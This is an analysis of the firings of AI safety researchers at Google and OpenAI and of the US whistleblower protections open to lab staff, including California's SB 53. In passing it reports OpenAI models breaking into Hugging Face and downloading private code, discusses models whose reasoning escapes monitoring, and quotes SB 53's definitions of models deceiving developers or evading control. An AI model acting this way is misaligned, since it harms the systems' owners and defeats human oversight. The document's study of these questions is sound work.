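Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff that the authors had given reviewers one day's notice instead of two weeks, and that the paper ignored relevant work on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru's colleagues answered that Google had often approved papers at short notice. Reuters reported that month that Google had introduced an extra review for papers on "sensitive topics" and had asked authors in at least three cases not to cast its technology in a negative light. An academic conference published the paper in March 2021 after peer review, which suggests the paper wasn't so poor that Google had to stop it, though publication doesn't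 answer Dean's specific criticisms.

Mitchell then used a script to search her work email for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Google locked her account in January 2021 and fired her in February, saying she had taken confidential business documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Anyone who gathers evidence for a complaint against an employer is likely to copy something confidential, so Google's account of what she did could be accurate even if the company fired her for supporting Gebru.

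Thousands of Google employees and outside academics signed a protest letter. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, apologised that Gebru's departure had led some staff to question their place at the company. Google changed how it handles some departures, but it did not publish the findings of its internal inquiry.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner at OpenAI

In April 2024, Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that OpenAI had dismissed Aschenbrenner, who worked on its Superalignment team, and a colleague, Pavel Izmailov. The dismissals followed an internal investigation, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*, but it wasn't clear what either man had supposedly leaked.

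Aschenbrenner gave his side in a podcast interview that June. He had written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its most important secrets, and had shared it with board members. The alleged leak involved a separate document. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports his claim that he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. The blog post *OpenAI #8: The Right to Warn* says he did so about six months before his dismissal. It also reports his claim that OpenAI told him the security memo was the reason it fired him rather than just giving him a warning.

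If OpenAI said that, it came close to admitting retaliation, since it would have punished him more severely for going to its own board. But nobody else has publicly confirmed the conversation. An OpenAI spokesperson told The New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure.

Other people have supported his warning about security, though not his account of the dismissal. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* cites five people who said staff had repeatedly complained to executives and the board. Some thought foreign governments could obtain sensitive information fairly easily, because anyone with access to the company's code could see the technical details of many projects.

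Aschenbrenner's dismissal may also have been political. Woo and Palazzolo describe him as an ally of Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, who had taken part in the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023. About 95% of staff signed a letter demanding Altman's return, and Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* notes that Aschenbrenner appears not to have signed. This suggests a possible motive, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI's leaders acted on it.

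### Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni at OpenAI

Korbak and Balesni became well known for their work on the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out. Before joining OpenAI, they led a 2025 paper, with Wang among its co-authors, urging labs to preserve their ability to read this reasoning. Labs had trained models to write it out because doing so made the models better at mathematics and coding, and the benefit for safety was a lucky side effect. A lab could instead build a model that does more of its reasoning in internal calculations that people can't read. Such a model might be more capable, but its misbehavior would be harder to catch.

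In the summer of 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid designs of this kind. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation reprinted by Hindustan Times, reports that Balesni posted a link to the proposal in an OpenAI chat channel with about two dozen members, including Jakub Pachocki. By August Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also sent a version to Greenblatt. He says he removed company secrets first and that OpenAI had authorised him to discuss the proposal with Greenblatt.

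Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and through that work he dealt with Greenblatt, a contractor on METR's team. The team spent six days in OpenAI's offices, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. Korbak complained internally that METR wouldn't get enough access, while Mia Glaese, the vice president responsible for research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property. Korbak and Greenblatt wrote to each other on OpenAI's internal chat system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

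Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. She had signed the July open letter "Pacing the Frontier" and had coined the term "pacing", which the letter popularised.

On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. Pachocki called the report "confused", although he too worried about a race towards models that nobody can monitor. Within weeks OpenAI began investigating the leak. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones.

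By Balesni's account in Hindustan Times, the investigators suspected that Greenblatt was behind the leak and wanted to read his Signal messages with the researchers. They found that some of the researchers had set these messages to disappear automatically. A week later, OpenAI called all three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them. The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October.

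OpenAI has publicly explained the firings only in general terms. It first said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company then told Fortune's reporter it had found a pattern of misconduct. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a 9 October note in which OpenAI's research leaders alleged a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond anything the three had described. They denied that the firings were related to safety concerns and said they preferred to keep employment matters private.

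The researchers say OpenAI gave each of them a more specific reason in person, but nothing in writing. Korbak says his was how he had communicated with METR. Balesni says his was talking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked intellectual property. Both say OpenAI's leaders also cited the disappearing messages. Wang says the company accused her of repeatedly accessing an executive's email.

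Korbak, Wang and Balesni answered these points on 8 October in an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They deny leaking to The Information and say they had no reason to, because the article undermined their efforts to get labs to agree on limits. Korbak says OpenAI was still writing its rules for the METR investigation while he worked on it, and that he tried to follow them as they stood at the time. Wang says OpenAI gave her access to the executive's email for recruiting and never removed it, although she had asked it to. She says her inbox mixed the executive's messages with her own, and that when she opened a sensitive one by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

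An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that using it wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. She also said OpenAI had no problem with Wang's access to the email account. That is hard to reconcile with the reason Wang says she heard, unless OpenAI objected to something she did with the emails. Wang says she didn't show their contents to anyone.

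Greenblatt denies being the source of any confidential information in The Information's article and says he never gives such information to reporters. His denial helps the researchers if OpenAI suspected that its secrets had reached the press through him. It doesn't establish what they sent him, although all three say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI. METR has since hired Greenblatt.

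Korbak believes OpenAI fired him for saying that the company was losing its ability to monitor what AI agents think, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni initially thought OpenAI had punished the fired researchers for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). He sounded less certain after the Journal's report on the Signal chats, saying part of him wished it had been "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

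OpenAI kept working with METR, though the researchers had feared it would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR and three other assessors, including Apollo Research, where Balesni had been a founding member. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, points out that the agreements offer much less than the employee-like access Altman had promised outside evaluators in September. The assessors can't read OpenAI's internal chat, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. METR's first assessment covers misbehaviour in a single large training run, whereas METR had proposed a broad survey.

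All three researchers criticised the agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise. Balesni said that in his last week at OpenAI he had watched auditors haggle over small improvements in access, and that nobody could tell him why they had to. Wang had already warned that employees would be too afraid to tell auditors what was going on. Apollo's terms don't remove that worry, since Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may, however, disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

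### How to tell retaliation from enforcement

Dismissing an employee who broke a confidentiality rule is still retaliation if the company would have kept someone who did the same thing but had never criticised the company. Four kinds of evidence help show whether a dismissal was retaliation, but much of that evidence is private.

| Evidence | Gebru and Mitchell | Aschenbrenner | Wang, Korbak and Balesni |
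|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of comparable staff | Partly public, from colleagues' accounts of other late papers | Not public | Mostly not public |
| Timing | Public | Partly public; the date he shared the document comes from him | Mostly public |
| Content shared | Gebru's paper is public; the files Mitchell allegedly took are not | Known from his description | Known from their descriptions |
| Procedure followed | Partly public, from published emails | Known from his account | Known mainly from their account |

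The most useful evidence of a lab's reasons is how it handled comparable cases. If Google routinely let other authors miss the two-week deadline, the deadline probably wasn't why it stopped Gebru's paper. For Aschenbrenner, the obvious comparison is Izmailov. If Izmailov had shared something similar without complaining to the board, his dismissal would suggest that OpenAI was enforcing a rule. But the first reports didn't establish what Izmailov had allegedly shared.

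One comparison from 2026 favours OpenAI. Korbak and colleagues say that 394 OpenAI employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", and the company plainly didn't dismiss them all. Calling for slower development wasn't enough to get someone fired. But the three researchers had done considerably more than sign a letter, so a better comparison would be with the other people OpenAI questioned about the leak. If some of them had also used disappearing messages with outsiders and kept their jobs, OpenAI would need to explain the difference. Korbak says such messages are a basic security practice across Silicon Valley, but OpenAI hasn't said how many of its staff use them for work or what happened to the others it questioned.

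Critics also cite OpenAI's record. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi compares the case with Aschenbrenner's and quotes former employees who regard the vague explanations as a familiar tactic. In early 2026 OpenAI had also fired a senior safety executive who opposed allowing erotica on ChatGPT. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. This history makes suspicion reasonable, but the earlier cases are also disputed, so even together they don't prove any of the accusations.

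Aschenbrenner shared his document six months before OpenAI dismissed him. When a company punishes an old offence soon after a new complaint, the complaint looks like the real cause, unless the company had only just discovered the offence. Knowing when OpenAI found out that he had shared the document would therefore help show why it dismissed him.

In 2026 the investigation followed a press leak, which gives OpenAI an explanation unrelated to anyone's views on safety. But the leak concerned the subject on which Korbak and Balesni had been pressing the company. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a commentary by Koch with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026), also points out that OpenAI dismissed the three employees two days after its president signed a voluntary White House accord that commits companies to work with an outside auditor. The timing is embarrassing for OpenAI,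 but it isn't much evidence of motive, because a company planning to retaliate would have had good reason to avoid that week.

Much could depend on what the researchers shared. A description of how OpenAI built Astra would be a trade secret, which even the signatories of "A Right to Warn" accepted that employees should protect, while a general argument for keeping models' reasoning readable would not. But it is hard to discuss a warning about a less readable design in detail without revealing something about the design. When Anthropic promised METR's staff access like that of employees, it excluded model architectures because of the high risk of leaks. So Balesni and OpenAI could have honestly disagreed about whether he had removed the secrets from his proposal.

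The Signal messages might have shown who was right, but at least some of them no longer exist. Either reluctance to leave evidence or ordinary caution about security would explain that. OpenAI has reason to worry about theft. Federal prosecutors announced on 13 October that they had charged one of its engineers with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. That case makes strict enforcement easier to understand, but it is not evidence about the three researchers.

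A fair procedure normally involves a clear rule set beforehand, a specific accusation and a chance to answer it. By the researchers' account, OpenAI fell short on all three. They say it was still developing its policies during the METR investigation, gave them no written details, and never asked them about a board-level memo they were rumoured to have shared. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin thought the official justification looked like a pretext because the reasons given in simultaneous meetings were weak and differed from one another.

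The differing reasons are less suspicious than he suggests, because a leak investigation that searches several people's phones and email can easily find a different breach by each of them. OpenAI's view that each breach was serious enough for dismissal is harder to explain, given that its leaders say they are "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. Wang's case is the most puzzling, because she says she reported her own mistake, and OpenAI could check most of her story against its server records.

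The public evidence establishes neither that OpenAI retaliated against the three nor that their dismissal was justified. OpenAI made the accusation and holds most of the records, so it is reasonable to expect more from the company than a general statement. thezvi suggests that OpenAI may have learned from Aschenbrenner's case to say less, since naming the offence made the company look worse. Privacy and possible litigation are more respectable reasons for silence, but they wouldn't prevent OpenAI from showing its evidence to an independent reviewer in confidence. Constantin reports that in late October, House Democrats led by Greg Casar asked the company what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why it was a fireable offence.

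## What protection does general law give?

In almost every US state, an employer can dismiss someone for any reason or none unless a law or contract forbids it. The constitutional right to free speech restrains governments rather than private companies, so it doesn't stop a lab from firing a critic. Even if OpenAI treated Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni unfairly, it acted unlawfully only if it broke a specific rule.

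The main candidates apply to employers in every industry:

| Rule | Whom it protects | What they may report | To whom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Employees, including many agency workers | A suspected breach of any statute or regulation | A government agency, a manager, a colleague with power to investigate or correct it, or a public body holding an inquiry | Reinstatement, lost pay, damages, and a penalty of up to $10,000 |
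| Dodd-Frank Act | Employees of listed and private companies | A suspected breach of securities law | The SEC, in writing | Reinstatement, double back pay and legal costs |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Anyone | A suspected breach of securities law | The SEC | The SEC can penalise whoever obstructs the report |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, section 806 | Employees of listed companies and of their contractors | Suspected fraud of certain kinds, or a breach of SEC rules | A federal agency, a member or committee of Congress, a supervisor or an internal investigator | Reinstatement, back pay and other losses |
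| 18 U.S.C. 1833(b) | Anyone who reveals a trade secret in a report | A suspected breach of any law | A government official or a lawyer, in confidence, or a court, under seal | Immunity from trade-secret claims |
| National Labor Relations Act | Most employees who aren't supervisors | Working conditions, lawful or not | Each other, the employer and sometimes the public | Reinstatement and back pay |

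### California's whistleblower statute

Section 1102.5 matters most to the labs' staff because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered in California. Its current wording comes from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 497* (2023), and the 2026 text of the California Labor Code's *§ 1102.5* shows no later amendment. To be protected, an employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the information reveals a breach of the law, so a reasonable mistake about the law does not remove the protection.

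The statute applies whether or not reporting problems is part of the employee's job. This matters for safety researchers, because a lab could otherwise argue that a researcher who reported a violation was just doing routine work. In *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that a report counts even if the person who receives it already knew about the violation. Managers at a lab will often know already, since they made the decision the employee is complaining about.

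The statute also protects employees who refuse to take part in something illegal, and it forbids company policies that stop staff from making the reports it covers. It applies even when an employer only believes that someone has made a report or might make one. A lab could therefore be liable for firing a researcher it wrongly suspected of going to a regulator.

To win in court, an employee has to show that the report contributed to the dismissal. Under section 1102.6, the company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee for legitimate reasons even without the report. How a lab treated comparable staff can therefore decide a case, and much of the burden of proof falls on the company, which has the personnel records.

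Section 98.6 adds a presumption in the employee's favour if the employer retaliates within 90 days, although the employer can rebut it. Some of Korbak's complaints about METR's access probably fell within the 90 days before OpenAI dismissed him. But he would first have to show that he reasonably thought OpenAI was breaking a law, and it's hard to identify a general statute that required OpenAI to let METR see more.

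An employee can also complain to the state's Labor Commissioner within a year, or later for good cause, under the California Labor Code's *Section 98.7* (2024). Investigators interview both sides and can subpoena evidence. The California Labor Commissioner's Office, in *Retaliation and Discrimination Complaints*, counts immigration-related threats as retaliation, which helps researchers on work visas. It also warns that the public can request information from its investigations, though it normally keeps witnesses' identities confidential.

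According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Protected employee conduct* (2023), one purpose of the 2023 bill was to ensure that the $10,000 penalty goes to the employee. The penalty is far less than the roughly $2 million in equity that Daniel Kokotajlo thought he had given up. But section 1105 also lets employees sue for damages, so a court could in principle compensate someone in his position for lost equity.

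### Reports to the SEC

Securities law applies to private companies as well as listed ones, so a lab that lies to investors about how it tests its models or where it got its training data may be committing fraud. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 protects employees who report such lies to the SEC and lets them sue in federal court for double back pay.

But Dodd-Frank protects employees from retaliation only if they tell the SEC before it happens. According to Middle Tennessee State University's *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers*, the property company Digital Realty fired Paul Somers, a vice president, after he reported possible securities violations to senior management. He sued under the Act, and the federal government supported his reading of it, arguing in a brief on the SEC website that Congress had used "whistleblower" in its ordinary sense. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in February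 2018. It held that the Act's ban on retaliation doesn't cover someone who hasn't reported a violation to the SEC, as SCOTUSblog's *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers* reports.

This can leave conscientious employees unprotected, because labs ask staff to raise concerns internally first, and most people would do that anyway. An OpenAI researcher who told only a manager that the company was misleading investors, and was fired the next day, would have no Dodd-Frank claim. The SEC's *Whistleblower Protections* (2024) says employees can write to the agency before or while reporting internally. It adds that people who are not protected from retaliation may still qualify for a financial award.

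Rule 21F-17, the basis of the 2024 complaint about OpenAI's contracts, is broader. Even a threat to enforce a confidentiality agreement can count as obstruction, according to the eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, the federal government's online copy of the rule. The rule applies even if the obstruction fails or the victim isn't an employee. In one case the SEC sued a company that offered to return investors' money only if they agreed not to report the company.

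The SEC had already charged other companies over terms like those alleged in the 2024 complaint. It charged the security firm Brink's over a requirement to notify the company first, and the insurer Health Net over limits on whistleblower rewards. Being private would not have protected OpenAI, since in 2023 the agency charged Monolith Resources, also privately held, over its separation agreements. A federal court in New York has also rejected the argument that the SEC exceeded its powers by applying rule 21F-17 to any "person", according to National Law Review's *Still more whether SEC exceeded its authority adopting rule 21F-17*.

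Only the SEC can enforce the rule, which limits the protection it gives. A researcher whose contract plainly violates it can send the agency a copy but can't sue the lab for the violation. If the SEC has other priorities, the rule goes unenforced.

### What changes when a lab lists its shares

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and other large companies. Section 806 protects employees of companies that have shares registered with the SEC or must file regular reports with it. It already covers employees of Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet. OpenAI and Anthropic were planning to go public as of September 2026, but Section 806 would not cover their employees until the companies met one of these conditions.

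Protection for reporting concerns to a manager would be the biggest improvement for a lab's staff. National Law Review's *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Dodd-Frank Act Whistleblower Protections* notes that Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees who report internally as well as those who report externally. Somers would have had a better claim under this Act because his employer, Digital Realty, was a listed company. The Act also covers reports to any member of Congress, even if no committee has opened an inquiry.

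An employee starts by complaining to the Department of Labor, normally within 180 days of the retaliation. If the department hasn't decided within 180 days, the employee can go to federal court. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court held that whistleblowers need to show only that their report contributed to the employer's action, not that the employer intended to retaliate. A company can't use an agreement signed before the dispute to force the claim into private arbitration, a protection that would have mattered under OpenAI's old exit papers.

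The employee must still reasonably believe that the company committed mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, broke an SEC rule, or broke a federal law against defrauding shareholders. A dangerous model is not in itself a violation of this kind. But a listed company has to publish much more about its business than a private one, including the main risks to it, and any of those statements could be misleading. Suppose a lab states in its prospectus that it completes a fixed set of safety tests before every release. An employee who knows that the lab skipped half of them might have evidence of fraud. However, the lab could avoid this problem without testing more, by promising less in its prospectus.

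### Trade secrets

A report about training practices can easily include a trade secret, such as a list of data sources or the design of an unreleased model. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity from criminal and civil liability under federal and state trade-secret law if they reveal a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer. They must do so "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". They are also immune if they include a secret in court papers filed under seal.

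The immunity in 18 U.S.C. 1833(b) applies to "any Federal or State trade secret law", but it doesn't forbid an employer to fire the person who made the disclosure. Employees need another statute to protect them from being fired, and California's Section 1102.5 doesn't apply to action that an employer takes against someone who violates the confidentiality of "trade secret information". A lab could therefore argue that it fired an engineer for revealing the secret, not for reporting the violation. The engineer would reply that Congress specifically allowed the disclosure. The wording of the two statutes doesn't settle who would win, but an engineer can reduce the risk by leaving out technical details that the agency doesn't need.

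The immunity doesn't excuse unlawful access to documents either. Someone in Margaret Mitchell's position, who searches company files for evidence, may get into trouble over the search even if they give the results only to a regulator.

Katyal argues that companies' ownership of their algorithms often prevents outsiders from checking them for discrimination, and wants stronger whistleblower protection to offset this. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 provides some of that protection, but its immunity covers only people who suspect a breach of law. A researcher who discloses a trade secret to reveal a danger that breaks no law is therefore not immune.

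### Speaking up as a group

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 covers employees whether or not they belong to a union. Section 7 gives them the right to act together for "mutual aid or protection". An employer that punishes them for doing so commits an unfair labor practice, and they have six months to file a charge with the National Labor Relations Board. The board can order reinstatement and back pay.

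Unlike the whistleblower statutes, the National Labor Relations Act doesn't require anyone to have broken a law. Testers who jointly complained about eighty-hour weeks before a launch would probably qualify for protection, even if the hours were legal. They might also keep that protection if they went to the press. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court accepted that employees can seek better conditions through channels outside their workplace.

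Most safety complaints are about the product, and labour law may not protect them. In *NLRB v. Electrical Workers* (1953), a television station fired technicians who had handed out leaflets during a contract dispute. The leaflets attacked the quality of the station's programmes without mentioning the dispute. The Supreme Court upheld the dismissals because the technicians had disparaged the product without linking their criticism to working conditions. Employees who hand out a leaflet calling their lab's chatbot unsafe could lose protection for the same reason.

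"Pacing the Frontier" was a group effort, but it concerned the speed of AI development, and it would be hard to argue that human extinction is a working condition. The Act also excludes supervisors, which may rule out researchers who lead teams, including some of the people who know most about a lab's decisions.

### Dangers that are legal

Most general whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but much of what worries safety researchers is legal. No general statute sets a minimum time for testing a chatbot, so OpenAI could compress its tests of GPT-4o into about a week without obviously breaking a statute. Its promise to devote 20% of its computing power to safety also did not have the force of a regulation.

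Richard Green inspected parts at a company that supplied aircraft manufacturers, and he complained internally that it was shipping parts that had failed inspection. The company later dismissed him. In *Green v. Ralee Engineering* (1998), the California Supreme Court let him sue for wrongful dismissal because federal regulations required manufacturers to inspect aircraft parts. A tester at an AI lab could make a similar complaint about a product that might do more damage, but have no such regulation to cite.

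The gap is worst for early warnings. Two OpenAI employees warned executives about poor monitoring months before the company's models broke into Hugging Face. Poor monitoring alone probably wasn't illegal. Breaking into another company's computers can be a federal crime, although the main offences require intent, and it isn't clear how a court would apply that requirement to an AI agent acting without instructions. So an employee who reported the break-in afterwards might have had a stronger legal position than the two employees whose warnings could have helped prevent it.

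A technical failing can become a legal one if the company owes someone a specific duty. In January 2025 the SEC charged Two Sigma with failing to address known vulnerabilities in its investment models. But Two Sigma manages clients' money and owes them duties that an AI lab doesn't owe to the public.

There is a reasonable case for limiting protection to breaches of law. Researchers disagree about how dangerous AI is, and a court can decide whether someone reasonably suspected an offence more easily than whether a week of testing was enough. Employers also need to be able to overrule staff without facing a lawsuit each time. But Congress has already accepted a wider test for most federal employees. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", even if no one has broken a law. The word "specific" would exclude a general fear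 of superintelligence but could cover a named model that had failed a particular test.

### Newspapers and outside researchers

None of the whistleblower statutes in the table protects employees who go to the press. Two Boeing auditors told the *Seattle Post-Intelligencer* about problems with the company's financial controls. They argued that Sarbanes-Oxley protected them because a news story could bring the information to Congress or a regulator. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), the federal appeals court that covers California held that the law protects only reports to the recipients it lists. The statutes would not have protected Suchir Balaji's interviews about OpenAI's training data, even if he had still worked there and a judge had accepted that his view of copyright was reasonable.

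Federal employees again have more protection. Robert MacLean, an air marshal, told a reporter that the government was cutting protection on overnight flights to save money. The government fired him for revealing sensitive security information, but in *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015) the Supreme Court ruled that no statute had specifically prohibited his disclosure. A lab employee who told a newspaper that the company had cut its safety tests to save time would have no equivalent protection.

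Research groups such as METR and Redwood Research aren't government agencies, so telling them about a problem generally has the same legal effect as telling a newspaper. There may be an exception when a lab hires outsiders to investigate. Sarbanes-Oxley covers reports to a person "working for the employer" who has authority to investigate misconduct, which might include an auditor on contract. But this would help only staff at a publicly listed lab who were reporting a kind of fraud the act covers. California's statute refers to "another employee", so it's less likely to cover reports to a contractor.

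Companies can fairly say that a regulator is better at keeping a secret than a journalist. But if a danger is lawful and the regulator has no power over it, the regulator may do nothing with the report. An employee with that kind of concern has to choose between telling someone who can't act and telling the public without protection.

### A data engineer and a safety tester

Bommasani and colleagues list data acquisition and pre-deployment testing among the areas where the public lacks information about AI. The table takes a hypothetical case from each area and applies only general law, not statutes written for AI. In the first case, a data engineer finds books from a pirate website in the training set. In the second, a tester finds that managers ended a series of safety tests halfway through so they could launch on time. Both employees work full-time at a private Californian lab, and neither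 is a supervisor.

| Whom they tell | Data engineer: pirated books | Tester: shortened safety tests |
|---|---|---|
| A manager | Section 1102.5 protects the engineer, who has good reason to suspect copyright infringement. Dodd-Frank doesn't apply. | Probably no protection, unless the tester reasonably believes that the lab broke a law, for example by telling customers it had finished the tests. |
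| A regulator | Section 1102.5 covers a report to a government or law enforcement agency, and section 1833(b) covers trade secrets disclosed in confidence. Dodd-Frank applies only to a written report to the SEC about securities law. | Hasty testing alone doesn't qualify. A written report to the SEC that the lab misled investors about the tests could qualify under both Dodd-Frank and section 1102.5. |
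| Congress | Section 1102.5 covers information given to a public body holding an inquiry, which should include a committee. An unsolicited letter to one member is less certain. | The tester still needs to suspect a breach of law. If the lab were listed, Sarbanes-Oxley would cover a report of suspected fraud to any member. |
| A newspaper | No whistleblower protection. The lab could dismiss the engineer and sue for breach of an NDA. | The same risks. The National Labor Relations Act might help if the tester and colleagues were protesting about their own working conditions. |

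The engineer is in a much better position, largely because Judge Alsup's ruling on pirated copies in *Bartz v. Anthropic* makes it easy to show reasonable cause. An engineer who objected to training on books the lab had bought would have a weaker argument, but not necessarily a hopeless one while appeals courts are undecided.

Which agency the engineer should tell is less obvious. The US Copyright Office registers works and advises on policy, but it doesn't prosecute infringement. The Justice Department can prosecute wilful infringement for financial gain. The SEC would be interested if the lab had hidden a large legal liability from investors, and Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement makes such a liability plausible. An engineer who honestly suspected both infringement and concealment from investors could write to the SEC before speaking to a manager, and so be protected by Dodd-Frank as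 well as the state law.

The tester's best chance of protection is to compare what happened with what the lab told others. If the lab told investors or customers that every test was complete, a complaint about rushed testing could count as a report of deception. Without such a statement, the tester may have much less protection than the engineer, even if the tester found the more dangerous problem.

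### Contractors and former staff

Labs use outside workers to label data, rate answers and test models. California's statute counts a "client employer" as an employer, so a lab can be liable for retaliating against many of the workers supplied by a staffing agency. The statute generally doesn't cover self-employed consultants. The trade-secret immunity expressly covers contractors and consultants, but it doesn't stop a lab from ending their contracts. The National Labor Relations Act excludes independent contractors.

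In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court held that Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees of private firms that work as contractors for listed companies. Someone at a small data-labelling company could therefore have a claim after reporting fraud connected with its work for Google or Meta.

Former employees can complain to California's Labor Commissioner about retaliation they suffered while employed. Section 1102.5 also forbids employers from punishing someone for a protected report they made in a previous job, so Anthropic couldn't dismiss a new recruit for having reported OpenAI to a regulator. Rule 21F-17 protects everyone, including people who left years ago.

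Protection is less certain for people who first speak out after leaving. They no longer have a job to lose, but they may still hold shares that they can sell only when the company lets them. Sarbanes-Oxley's regulations define "employee" to include former staff, but section 1102.5 does not make clear whether the word covers them. If OpenAI had responded to Jacob Coxon's criticism by excluding him from a share sale, he would have struggled to find a remedy in these statutes, because he was telling the public about dangers that mostly did not involve breaking the law. He might have had to rely on his contract.

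## What do laws written for AI employees add?

General whistleblower law mostly protects people who report illegal conduct, so an employee worried about a danger that breaks no law has little protection. Legislators can extend protection to reports of danger, and they can impose new duties on labs so that more of what worries employees becomes a violation they can report. California did both, within narrow limits, in SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*. A bill pending in the US Senate would protect reports of danger nationwide.

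### The reasoning behind SB 53

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill on frontier AI safety, and asked three experts to help the state find a better approach. The report that followed in June 2025, by Bommasani and colleagues, did not endorse a particular bill but recommended a policy of "trust but verify". Developers know their own technology best, so the state should start from what they disclose, but someone independent has to be able to check it. Whistleblowers and outside researchers who test the models can do some of that checking.

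Starting from the federal Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, Bommasani and colleagues asked whom a law for AI should cover, what those people should be able to report, and to whom. Most existing laws for private companies cover all employees. They thought adding contractors would make labs more accountable but would cost more, because companies might need extra reporting channels. They also suggested that legislators look beyond breaches of law and consider protecting "good faith" reports of risk, an idea from cybersecurity. They chose not to address enforcement or non-disclosure agreements.

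The legislature cited the report in SB 53's findings and partly followed its suggestion about topics. The law's coverage was much narrower than that of the laws Bommasani and colleagues had surveyed, since it gave the new rights to only some employees.

### Whom it covers and what they can report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to any company that has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. Some duties apply only to "large" developers, which had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

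A "covered employee" at such a company is someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include the theft of a model's weights that leads to injury or loss of property, and a loss of control that injures or kills someone. They also include a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

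Covered employees can report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing at least one of these things:

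- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evading the control of its developer or user

Under SB 53, a fall in a company's share value doesn't count as property damage. The law also excludes the risk from information a model gives out if people can already find much the same information elsewhere.

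An employee can report a danger before anyone is hurt, and needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that it exists. But the potential harm must be very large. If an OpenAI employee had warned the state in June 2026 that unmonitored models might break into other companies' computers, the warning would have described the kind of act the law covers. The employee would also have needed grounds for thinking that an attack could do $1 billion of damage or seriously hurt more than 50 people. The Hugging Face break-in, in which the models downloaded private source code, probably fell well short of that.

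Covered employees can also report violations of the rest of SB 53, and this may be more useful in practice. Large developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they test for and manage catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results. They can't make materially false or misleading statements about any of this, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

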